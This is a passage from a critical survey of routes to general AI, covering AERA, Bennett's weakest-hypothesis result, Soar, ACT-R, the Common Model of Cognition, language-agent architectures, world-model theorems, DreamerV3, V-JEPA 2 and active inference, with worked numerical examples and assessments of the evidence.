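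In 2014 Thórisson, Eric Nivel and colleagues reported AERA's best-known demonstration. An agent watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling and learned to take part in one, using speech and pointing gestures. The researchers gave it the goals of interviewer and interviewee and a small set of basic concepts, but no grammar, and it picked up a vocabulary of about 100 words. This is impressive learning from little experience, but it is weak evidence for such a large claim about self-improvement because it took place in one setting with goals that people had chosen.

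### The weakest hypothesis that fits

When a system has little data, several hypotheses will often fit the data equally well. The minimum description length principle is to choose the shortest, while Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, favours the one that rules out the least.

Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, starts from a finite vocabulary of basic claims, each true or false of the world. A statement is a set of claims that can be true together, and its length is the number of claims in it. Its extension is the set of all statements that contain it, and its weakness is the size of that extension. Length does not determine weakness, since "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, while a long statement can assert almost nothing.

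Bennett gives a small example with six statements, in which each letter is a claim. The learner knows whether three of them are correct.

| Statement | Status | "Contains z" | "Contains j and k" |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcdjkz | Correct | Allows | Allows |
| ebgdjkz | Correct | Allows | Allows |
| ebcdk | Incorrect | Rules out | Rules out |
| afcdj | Unknown | Rules out | Rules out |
| afchjk | Unknown | Rules out | Allows |
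| efghjk | Unknown | Rules out | Allows |

Both hypotheses fit what the learner knows. "Contains z" is shorter, but "contains j and k" is weaker because it allows four statements instead of two.

Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis has the best chance of carrying over to a larger task. Each of the three unknown statements may or may not be correct, so there are eight possible sets of correct statements. He counts a hypothesis as carrying over to every set it allows, so "contains j and k" carries over to four of the eight and "contains z" to one.

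This seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that the two hypotheses should tie under equal weighting. One has an advantage because Bennett's count does not penalise a hypothesis for allowing statements that turn out to be wrong. If a hypothesis had to allow every correct statement and rule out every incorrect one, each hypothesis would match exactly one of the eight sets, and they would tie. Bennett's way of counting may suit some tasks, but it is an assumption, and the proof depends on it.

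Bennett also compared the two preferences in an experiment on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight binary digits, four of input and four of output, so there were 16 correct strings for each operation. Bennett gave a program some of these strings, and it found the weakest and the shortest logical rules that fitted them. The program then used each rule to try to fill in a missing digit in each of the 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples and counted a rule as successful only if it recovered all 16 strings.

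| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule succeeds | Shortest rule succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. (Bennett later described this as an improvement of 110–500%, but it is 10–400%.) The factor of 5 comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, and the difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error. The results with 14 examples are more convincing, but even there the shortest rule recovered on average 91% of the strings for addition and 93% for multiplication, so it was usually nearly right.

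The experiment shows that the shortest rule is not always the best choice, at least in this language and for these two operations. It can't show more than that, because the tasks were tiny and the data contained no errors. It also measured length in a simple logic without loops, whereas Solomonoff's prior would favour a short program that adds numbers of any size. Counting everything a hypothesis allows is easy with eight digits but quickly becomes impractical with more, so weakness, like Kolmogorov complexity, would need an approximation.

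In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett accepts Wang's view of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and uses it to define an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" could set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Under this definition, a system adapts better if it needs less data and energy. The standard is demanding, but Bennett does not specify which scientist to compare a system with or which experiments would show whether it qualifies.

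### The missing benchmark results

Neither NARS nor AERA has matched large trained models on any widely used benchmark. Wang replies that he did not build NARS to compete with them, and he recommends using an existing efficient solution when a task has one. NARS is for cases where data arrive piece by piece, time is short and the goal is not a single fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. He thinks deep learning is poorly suited to these cases. He also rejects fixed sets of problems as a measure of intelligence. He argues that people have similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better, but engineers can build a machine to do well on one test and nothing else.

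This is a good reason not to infer too much from a high score, but it doesn't explain why NARS doesn't have one. If NARS can acquire skills in any domain from experience, someone could give it the experience a benchmark requires and report how well it does.

Bennett criticizes large models more directly. He grants that making them bigger will "eventually" work, but thinks they need far too much data and energy and that models like GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty. The last claim is hard to reconcile with o3's high score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Bennett classes o3 as a hybrid of search and approximation, and he expects an artificial scientist to be a hybrid too, so the score counts against his description of trained models more than against his forecast.

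Wang's complaint about data and energy is easier to test. A trial on his terms would give a trained model and NARS the same modest computer and a stream of unfamiliar tasks with deadlines, and would count the model's training as prior experience.

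## Cognitive architectures

NARS handles every task with the same memory and inference rules, and only its beliefs change. Cognitive architectures take a similar approach. Each is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support everything a mind does, and the memories hold replaceable knowledge for each task. The idea owes much to Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, who came to it because he thought the results of experimental psychology were not combining into a unified theory of the mind.

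### Newell's case for a single structure

*You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) lists 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's tendency to recall the last items of a list best, and 24 either-or questions, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. Newell's colleagues seemed to expect that enough answers would add up to a theory of the mind, but he objected that the questions never got settled. For example, a puzzle about how people report sounds played to both ears at once had occupied researchers for 18 years and produced hundreds of papers.

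He put much of the blame on people's ability to do the same task in different ways. Someone who multiplies 17 by 638 mentally can add 10 × 638 to 7 × 638, or add 17 × 600 to 17 × 38. The two methods make different demands on memory, so the average solution time across both may describe neither. A theorist who doesn't know which method a person used can always explain a result that doesn't fit the theory by suggesting that the person used a different method.

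A theory has to limit the methods available to a mind. Newell compared the problem to a programming language, which has basic operations, such as addition, and a control structure, the rules that determine which operation comes next. Psychologists had proposed memories and operations but left out the control structure, so they could make up a new one for each task. One of his remedies was to build a single system that could take the instructions for many different experiments and perform them all. A variant was a program that could take a whole intelligence test. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell wrote that "a single system (mind) produces all aspects of behavior".

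*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objects that Newell had not dealt with the problem of irrelevant specification. A running program has to settle many details that its theory does not specify, such as how it stores a list. If the program behaves differently from people, the fault may be in the theory or in one of those details. The critique accepts that unified theories are still possible. Newell's argument gives psychologists a good reason to want one theory of the human mind, but its target is narrower than AGI, because a machine could be general without having the same fixed structure.

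### Soar builds a tower

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar, the best-known attempt at such a system, in the early 1980s. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) explains that Soar stores skills as if–then rules and keeps a description of the current situation in working memory. Some rules propose operators, which are actions that change the situation, and others evaluate these operators or carry them out.

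Soar's manual illustrates this with three blocks, A, B and C, that start on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Soar begins each decision cycle by taking in any new information, and then every rule that matches the situation fires. One rule might mark a block with nothing on it as clear. Others propose six moves, since each block can go onto either of the other two. Evaluation rules then add preferences, such as that one move is better than another. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator.

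The manual's program instructs Soar to treat all six moves as equally acceptable, so Soar picks one at random. If the programmer removes that instruction, Soar has no basis for choosing and reaches an impasse. It then opens a substate, a separate workspace for settling the choice, where it can simulate each move and look ahead. The table shows what a complete search would find.

| First move | Further moves needed |
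|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 |
| B onto A | 2 |
| A onto B, A onto C, C onto A, or C onto B | 3 |

The substate returns a preference for moving B onto C, which resolves the impasse. Soar selects that operator, and its application rules record that B is now on C and C is no longer clear. If Soar were controlling a robot, it would send the command to the arm at the end of the cycle. In the next cycle, the possible moves are A onto B, B onto A, and B back to the table. Soar reaches another impasse, looks ahead again, and finishes the tower by moving A onto B.

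Soar also learns from each impasse, by a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the substate's result and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. After the first impasse, the new rule might be "If all three blocks are clear and on the table, prefer to move the middle block of the planned tower onto the bottom one." The next time Soar faces this choice, it can decide without a search. But if the programmer wrote the goal so that it mentions A, B and C by name, the new rule will probably work only for blocks with those names.

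An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. Soar uses this second kind of impasse to break large tasks into smaller ones. A robot that selects "fetch" may have no single rule for fetching, so it opens a substate and selects smaller operators there, such as finding the object and going to it. Soar therefore needs no separate planning module.

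According to the Soar manual, the architecture's design assumes that all deliberate, goal-oriented behaviour consists of selecting and applying operators. This principle is domain-independent, and ordinary computers can run a system based on it. Laird reports decision cycles of around 50 milliseconds or less, even with millions of items in long-term memory. But the assumption is hard to disprove, because a programmer can express almost any procedure as a series of operators.

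### Where the rules came from

Soar cannot solve any problem without added procedural knowledge. Even for the tower, someone had to write rules for proposing moves, describing their effects and recognising the goal. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated US military aircraft in training exercises in the 1990s, has more than 8,000 rules.

Chunking does little to reduce this work, because it stores conclusions that a substate has already reached. If Soar has no knowledge of what happens when a block moves, the look-ahead fails and there is nothing to store. Chunking speeds up reasoning that an agent can already do, but the agent must get new facts from another source.

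A human teacher can be that source. Rosie, a Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including noughts and crosses and Sudoku, from instructions in restricted English. It learns the goal, the legal moves and special terms such as "captured", and can generalise from a single lesson. However, Laird admits that Rosie can learn little more without close human guidance and can't form new abstract concepts by itself.

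Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He judged that it had eight of them and partially had five, but lacked a sense of self and common sense. He added that a harsher judge would mark many of the eight as partial, because success on a few tasks doesn't prove that a capability is broad. After 40 years of work on Soar, he thought it most lacked the ability to build itself up from its architecture and some innate knowledge into a capable agent. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) notes more generally that agents built on cognitive architectures demonstrate only some of the capabilities that the theories describe.

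I think the reliance on hand-written rules follows from what the architectures were for.

A psychologist who models an adult doing arithmetic can assume that the person already knows arithmetic and study how they use it. A general machine needs a source for its knowledge, and a fixed arrangement of memories does not provide one.

### What ACT-R remembers

ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly a tool for modelling people. Soar's working memory has no size limit, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out, whereas ACT-R's consists of a few small buffers. ACT-R therefore has to keep fetching facts from long-term memory, and it gives each fact an activation that determines how easily it can do so:

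A = ln(Σ tₖ^(−d)) + Σ WⱼSⱼ + ε.

In the first sum, tₖ is the time since the kth use of the fact, and d is the decay rate, which modellers usually set to 0.5. The second sum covers the items currently in mind. Wⱼ is the attention that item j receives, and Sⱼ is how strongly that item is associated with the fact. The last term, ε, is random noise.

Suppose ACT-R used a fact 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The first sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, and its logarithm is −0.22. If the current context contains one related item, with W = 0.5 and S = 2, that item adds 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the activation without noise is 0.78.

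The predicted retrieval time is F × e^(−A). If F is 1 second, ACT-R needs 0.46 seconds to retrieve the fact, compared with 1.25 seconds without the related item. After an hour without use or a related item, the activation falls to about −3 and the predicted time rises to 20 seconds. In practice, modellers set an activation threshold below which retrieval fails, so ACT-R would probably fail to retrieve the fact.

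The equation assumes that facts used often and recently, or connected with the present situation, are most likely to be needed. Soar has since adopted the same method for its store of facts. Laird gives the example of the word "bank", which should bring a riverbank to mind for someone in a canoe. The equation predicts times and errors, so experiments can contradict it, although modellers have some freedom to adjust F, d and the threshold.

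### The Common Model and its brain-imaging test

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. They drew on similarities between Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture by Rosenbloom. The model has five parts: perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and experiences, and a procedural memory for skills. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) counts 16 further assumptions about how these parts work. One is that a cycle of about 50 milliseconds drives human behaviour, and another is that planning comes from a sequence of such cycles instead of a special module.

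*A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls the Common Model "abstract, radically incomplete, and not directly executable". The model includes only what its community agrees is necessary for a human-like mind, and there is still no consensus on emotion or on reasoning about one's own thinking. The organisers of USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* explained that an omission often means only that researchers have yet to agree.

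Agreement between architectures is fairly weak evidence here, because their builders have worked together for decades and borrowed from one another. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standard of evidence behind the claimed convergence. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objected to the comparison with particle physics, whose standard model has symmetry laws that make it predictive.

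Andrea Stocco and colleagues looked for independent evidence for the Common Model of Cognition in brain scans. Their 2021 study used data from 200 participants and seven tasks, according to *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021). They matched each part of the model to a brain region, for example working memory to the prefrontal cortex and procedural memory to the basal ganglia. They then tested whether the model's connections could account for the activity in those regions.

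Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the method, which represents brain activity as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx,

where y is the activity in the five regions, A contains the strengths of the connections between them, x represents outside events such as a picture appearing, and C contains the effects of those events. Each theory specifies which connections exist, and a computer then finds the strengths that best fit the scans. The 2021 study compared the Common Model with six rivals. In three of them, all signals passed through a single hub, and in the other three they moved through a hierarchy from perception to action. The Common Model fitted best.

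Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison on 168 people who were resting in the scanner, and the evidence again favoured the Common Model, by a factor of more than 10^250 over every rival. That figure is the product of the factors for all 168 people and assumes that they share one architecture, so an average factor of about 31 per person is enough to produce it. A more cautious analysis, which allowed different architectures to fit different people, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the most widespread.

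These results support the Common Model's connections over those of six alternatives, but they do not show that a mind needs the model's five parts, because every alternative had the same five. The method can only compare networks that researchers propose. The Common Model is also similar to one of the alternatives, the network with working memory as its hub, and differs mainly by adding a direct link between perception and action.

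Even the connections between the model's components are not settled. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* (Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of the model in 70 people with Parkinson's disease and 41 without. In the better version, the basal ganglia regulate signals on their way to the prefrontal cortex instead of sending signals there directly. This regulation was stronger in the patients, although the researchers had predicted it would be weaker.

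### One store for several kinds of reasoning

Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon makes fewer assumptions about how a human mind is organised. It lets several reasoning and learning methods work on a shared store called the Atomspace. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the store as a network of nodes and links that can be programmed in a language called MeTTa. For example, a learning method could add the pattern that wet floors are slippery, and a logical method could then use it to infer that a wet kitchen floor is slippery. MeTTa programs are also part of the network, so one program can inspect and rewrite another.

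*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains how Hyperon could include language models. They would form a "neural space" outside the Atomspace, Hyperon's main store, and MeTTa programs would query both in much the same way.

The 2023 design is for an infrastructure on which people could build a general system. A common format lets the methods exchange results but doesn't determine which one should run next, the problem of control that Newell raised. To show that the combination produces more general intelligence, researchers would have to compare the full system with each method alone on tasks that none of the methods was designed for.

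### What language-model agents kept

Large language models supply much of the knowledge that Soar's programmers had to write by hand. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model to turn plain text into Soar rules. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, Soar consults a language model when it reaches an impasse and stores the answer as a permanent rule. Chunking, the process that creates these rules, ensures that each rule is faithful to the reasoning behind it, so a wrong answer from the language model may also become a permanent rule.

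Most developers instead put the language model at the centre, with memories, planners and tools around it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, connected such agents to the older tradition through a framework called CoALA, which gives an agent a working memory and long-term memories for experiences, facts and skills. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises it, the agent proposes, evaluates and selects actions, which may be internal, such as updating a memory, or external, such as using a tool. This is close to Soar's decision cycle, but a language model does much of what the rules do in Soar.

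CoALA leaves out some of the mechanisms that made the older systems precise. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that it prescribes neither a chunking mechanism nor activation formulas. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) adds that CoALA distinguishes memory for facts from memory for experiences but does not give them different rules for updating or forgetting. An agent should keep a fact, such as an office's opening hours, until a newer one replaces it, but its memory of a correction a user made yesterday should fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behaviour.

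*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) examines how much of ten older architectures survives in eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems. It compares working mechanisms because a shared label such as "memory" can refer to very different things. For example, saving an agent's state does not reproduce Soar's impasses unless a specific kind of failure opens a separate workspace for resolving that failure.

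Many of the old mechanisms have reappeared, often because developers arrived at them independently. Once Voyager has verified a behaviour, it saves it as a reusable skill, much as chunking saves solutions. SkVM also monitors its compiled skills, revises them after failures and restores an earlier version if a revision makes things worse. But Fan and Lan found no system with Soar's full sequence, in which an agent identifies the kind of failure, resolves it in a protected workspace and stores the solution with the conditions under which it holds. They also found none that, like ACT-R, used a single rule to connect a memory's activation with its retrieval time and the expected usefulness of the resulting action.

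Fan and Lan's ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. The ratings record only which mechanisms exist, and Fan and Lan do not claim that the older ones improve performance. They propose testing each missing combination against the closest existing system. A fair test of Soar's sequence would give two agents the same language model, tools and computing budget, and add the sequence to only one. If that agent did better only on problems it had already met, the sequence would be saving it work, as chunking does in Soar. An advantage on unfamiliar problems would be stronger evidence that the structure contributes to general intelligence. Researchers can test memory in a similar way by running the same model with and without it on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

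## World models, active inference and embodiment

Soar can look ahead only if someone has written rules for what happens when a block moves. A world model is an internal model that predicts the results of actions. A machine that learned its own could look ahead in situations its designers never described. Many researchers hold that a general agent must be able to predict the results of its actions. This principle addresses a gap in compression, which alone gives a learner no reason to find out what its actions will cause.

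*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" to mean different things, including models of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. Some agents write their world model as a program while playing an ARC-AGI-3 game. The strictest meaning comes from reinforcement learning, where a world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

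### A theorem about capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the principle in this strict sense. They showed that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent choose between goals can work out how its environment behaves.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. The goal and the history so far fully determine its next action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times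 the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof turns a question about probability into a choice between goals. Suppose a robot's wheels slip, so an attempt to move north from a certain square succeeds with probability p, which the tester doesn't know. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot can press button A and then succeed in at most k of its next ten attempts to move north from that square, or press button B and then succeed in more than k. The table shows the chances of meeting the goal each way if p is 0.7.

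| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

An ideal robot switches buttons at k = 7, so the tester estimates p as 7/10. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, and the error is at most

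|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where p̂ is the estimate. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is then within 0.15 of the truth, and with 1,000 attempts it is within 0.015. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent concerned only with the very next state puts no useful limit on any of these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

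They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A lookup table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense, even though it wouldn't predict anything.

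The goals in the proof also nearly amount to questions about p. An agent that can always tell whether more than seven successes in ten are likely has to know p fairly well, so the result depends largely on how competence is defined. This is easier to see in Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the theorem to partly random choices and to states the agent cannot fully see. In the proof for partly hidden states, an agent can do as well as possible by picking the likelier option and then moving at random, because it has unlimited time to reach the right square. It only needs to understand the arithmetic behind the first choice. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that an agent need not know its environment if its goals concern only what it observes. Goyal and Yadav, in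 *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also extend the theorem to hidden states, for environments that restart from time to time.

Real tasks include choices of this kind. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either try to repair a machine or look for an engineer. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chances with each option, though a rough comparison is often enough.

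A real agent's competence is also uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for an imperfect agent that considers only its goal and the current state, no failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth. The proof does not cover agents with memory. Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as the login step on which a long web task depends. However, their algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, so testers can use it only to check knowledge they already have. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) instead relaxes the original assumption, requiring good performance only on average over the test goals.

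These results support a modest version of the principle. An agent that reliably chooses well between long plans must have accurate information about the parts of its environment that determine which plan is better, but it may be badly wrong about the rest.

### Training in imagination

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, learns a world model explicitly and uses it as a place to practise. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe how it works:

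1. **Encode.** A network compresses each image into a short code, z. A decoder has to rebuild the image from the code and a running memory, h, so together they must retain what the image contains.
2. **Predict.** The system updates its memory from the previous memory, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). From hₜ alone it predicts the next code, before it sees the next image. With the code as well, it predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue.
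3. **Imagine.** Starting from a remembered situation, a network called the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps. This happens entirely in codes, without generating images.
4. **Judge.** A third network, the critic, estimates the reward to come after those 16 steps. Training makes the actor favour actions that turn out better than the critic expected.
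5. **Act.** In the real environment, the actor chooses immediately, without looking ahead. The system stores what happens and learns from it later.

In step 2, training moves the predicted code towards the real one and, more weakly, the real code towards the prediction. The second adjustment makes the real code easier to predict, but taken too far it would do so by leaving the code with no information. DreamerV3 therefore ignores any gap between the two codes of less than about 1.44 bits.

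Another difficulty is that one game may pay 1 point for a success and another 1,000. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. Techniques like this let Hafner and colleagues use the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. DreamerV3 beat PPO, a standard general-purpose algorithm, in all eight, and it matched or beat most of the specialised methods. (EfficientZero held the record on a test that allows two hours of Atari play, but under different conditions.)

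DreamerV3 is a general algorithm, but each agent it produces is specific to one task. It uses the same configuration for every task and starts training from scratch each time, so what an agent learns in one Atari game does not carry over to the next. Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all domains to future work.

DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player has to gather wood, craft a series of better tools and dig deep underground to find a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. All ten DreamerV3 runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, without learning from recordings of human play. Hafner and colleagues report on their project page that the first diamond came at 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time.

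People still supplied some knowledge of the game. They rewarded 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, let the agent craft an item with a single action, and made blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for up to 400 steps. An agent choosing at random among its 25 actions would hold the button for 400 steps with a probability of about 10^−560.

The team also tested which signals DreamerV3 learns from, and found that reconstructing images contributed much more to its performance than predicting rewards did. This is some evidence against the idea that reward is enough, at least as an explanation of how this system learns to interpret images.

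A successor, Dreamer 4, never practised in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then had it practise inside its own world model, using mouse and keyboard actions. It found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and copied the human players made the pickaxe in 11%. Practising in the world model therefore helped, though Dreamer 4 still very rarely found a diamond.

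People could also play inside Dreamer 4's world model, where they completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. They completed 5 in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

DreamerV3's decoder reconstructs the whole image from the codes, so the codes have to include details that are unpredictable or unnecessary. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed leaving the decoder out. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network predicts a representation of the missing part of a scene rather than its pixels. For a video of a tree in the wind, the representation can keep the path of a passing bird and omit the position of each leaf.

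Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network of this kind with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each video and minimised

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

the total absolute difference between a prediction and its target over the hidden patches. Here x is the video with patches missing and y is the complete video. The encoder E turns x into a representation, Δ marks where the missing patches were, and the predictor P guesses their representations. The target comes from Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

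An encoder could satisfy this objective perfectly by giving every video the same representation, but that representation would carry no information about the video. Assran and colleagues guard against this by updating Ē only as a running average of E's weights, rather than training it directly.

The trained encoder identified the action in 77.3% of clips on a test of motion understanding. On a test of predicting what someone in a kitchen will do next, it improved on the previous best result by 44%. Neither test required the model to act, and the video contained no record of people's muscle commands. To apply the encoder to robots, the team froze it and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, along with records of the arm's movements.

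To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, searches for a series of movements whose predicted result is close to it, and replans as it moves. Robot arms in two laboratories grasped, picked up and placed unfamiliar objects this way, although the team had collected no data in those laboratories and gave no rewards. This is a good example of transfer to new surroundings, but the tasks were short. People also supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, so the robots did not have to break the tasks into steps themselves, which is a large part of planning a long task.

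*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes JEPA as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". These two properties can differ, since a dice roll is unpredictable but matters a great deal to the players, while a clock on the wall is predictable and usually irrelevant. JEPA's objective favours what is predictable, so relevance has to come from the choice of videos or from later training. Assran and colleagues argue that planning by generating video takes a lot of computation, which is a practical reason to plan with representations instead. However, Dreamer 4 shows that a model trained to reproduce images can learn a lot about how objects interact.

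### The free energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, arrived at prediction from the study of brains. His free energy principle is that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity measures how badly a set of beliefs accounts for an observation. If o is the observation, s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the belief about s, and p is the system's model, then

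F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)],

where the sum runs over the possible states. It splits into complexity minus accuracy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s).

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, p(s), and accuracy is how well the belief predicts the observation. The balance between complexity and accuracy resembles the one in minimum description length.

Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that a door is open. Its sensor reports "shut" for 80% of shut doors and 10% of open ones. The sensor now reports "shut". The table compares three beliefs the robot could adopt.

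| Belief that the door is open | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (ignore the sensor) | 0 | −1.89 | 1.89 |
| 33% | 0.51 | −0.92 | 1.43 |
| 0% (trust the sensor completely) | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.83 |

Free energy is lowest when the robot's belief is 33%, the value given by Bayes' rule. No belief can bring it below 1.43, which is −ln 0.24, where 0.24 is the overall probability that the sensor reports "shut". To reduce free energy further, the robot would have to act and obtain an observation to which its model assigns a higher probability.

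### How active inference chooses actions

Active inference is the theory of action that Friston and others built on this idea. The designer gives the agent a goal by making some observations probable in advance, so that a robot "expects" to find itself charging. The agent then favours the action with the lowest expected free energy:

G = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain).

The log preference is the logarithm of the probability that the designer assigned to an observation. Information gain is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the world to shrink.

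Imagine that a charger is equally likely to be in the left or right passage, and that a sign gives the correct answer. Let the log preferences be 0 for finding the charger, −6 for a dead end, and −2 for reading the sign or waiting. (Adding the same constant to all of them would change nothing.)

| Action | Expected log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the left passage | −3 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
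| Read the sign | −2 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Wait | −2 | 0 | 2.00 |

The robot reads the sign. If it were already 90% sure that the charger was on the left, it would enter the left passage without reading the sign, because G would be 0.27 for entering and 1.67 for reading. An active-inference agent's score includes the value of gaining information, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW needed random exploration. But the designer still has to choose the agent's preferences, just as someone has to choose AIXI's reward.

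### Can anything count against it?

Critics call the free energy principle unfalsifiable. A moth that flies into a flame seems to minimise surprise poorly, but a defender can always say that the moth's model makes flames probable. Critics also dispute the mathematics. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), by Friston and colleagues, responds to a technical critique of an early version of the principle.

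Defenders largely accept the charge but deny that it matters. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to simulate a ball's flight but not to learn how to throw one. On this view, the free energy principle is a mathematical description of things defined in a certain way, so it cannot be false, although a claim that it applies to a particular phenomenon can be.

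The testable claims are in the process models, which specify how a system reduces free energy. One example is predictive coding, the proposal that some brain cells signal the difference between the brain's predictions and the input from the senses. If experimenters looked for these signals and didn't find them, that would be evidence against predictive coding but not against the free energy principle.

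The comparison with physics is fair, but it weakens the free energy principle as a principle of intelligence. A description that fits everything with a stable boundary fits both clever and stupid machines, so it can't explain the difference between them. Richens and colleagues note that active inference assumes agents have world models, whereas their theorem derives world models from competence, which is measurable.

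Researchers can still test whether active inference produces good agents by building them. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an active inference agent that, according to the paper's title, learns to play games "in minutes". The agent divides an image into objects, sorts their movements into types such as falling and bouncing, and learns which combinations of objects and actions lead to which results. It adds new objects to its model as they appear.

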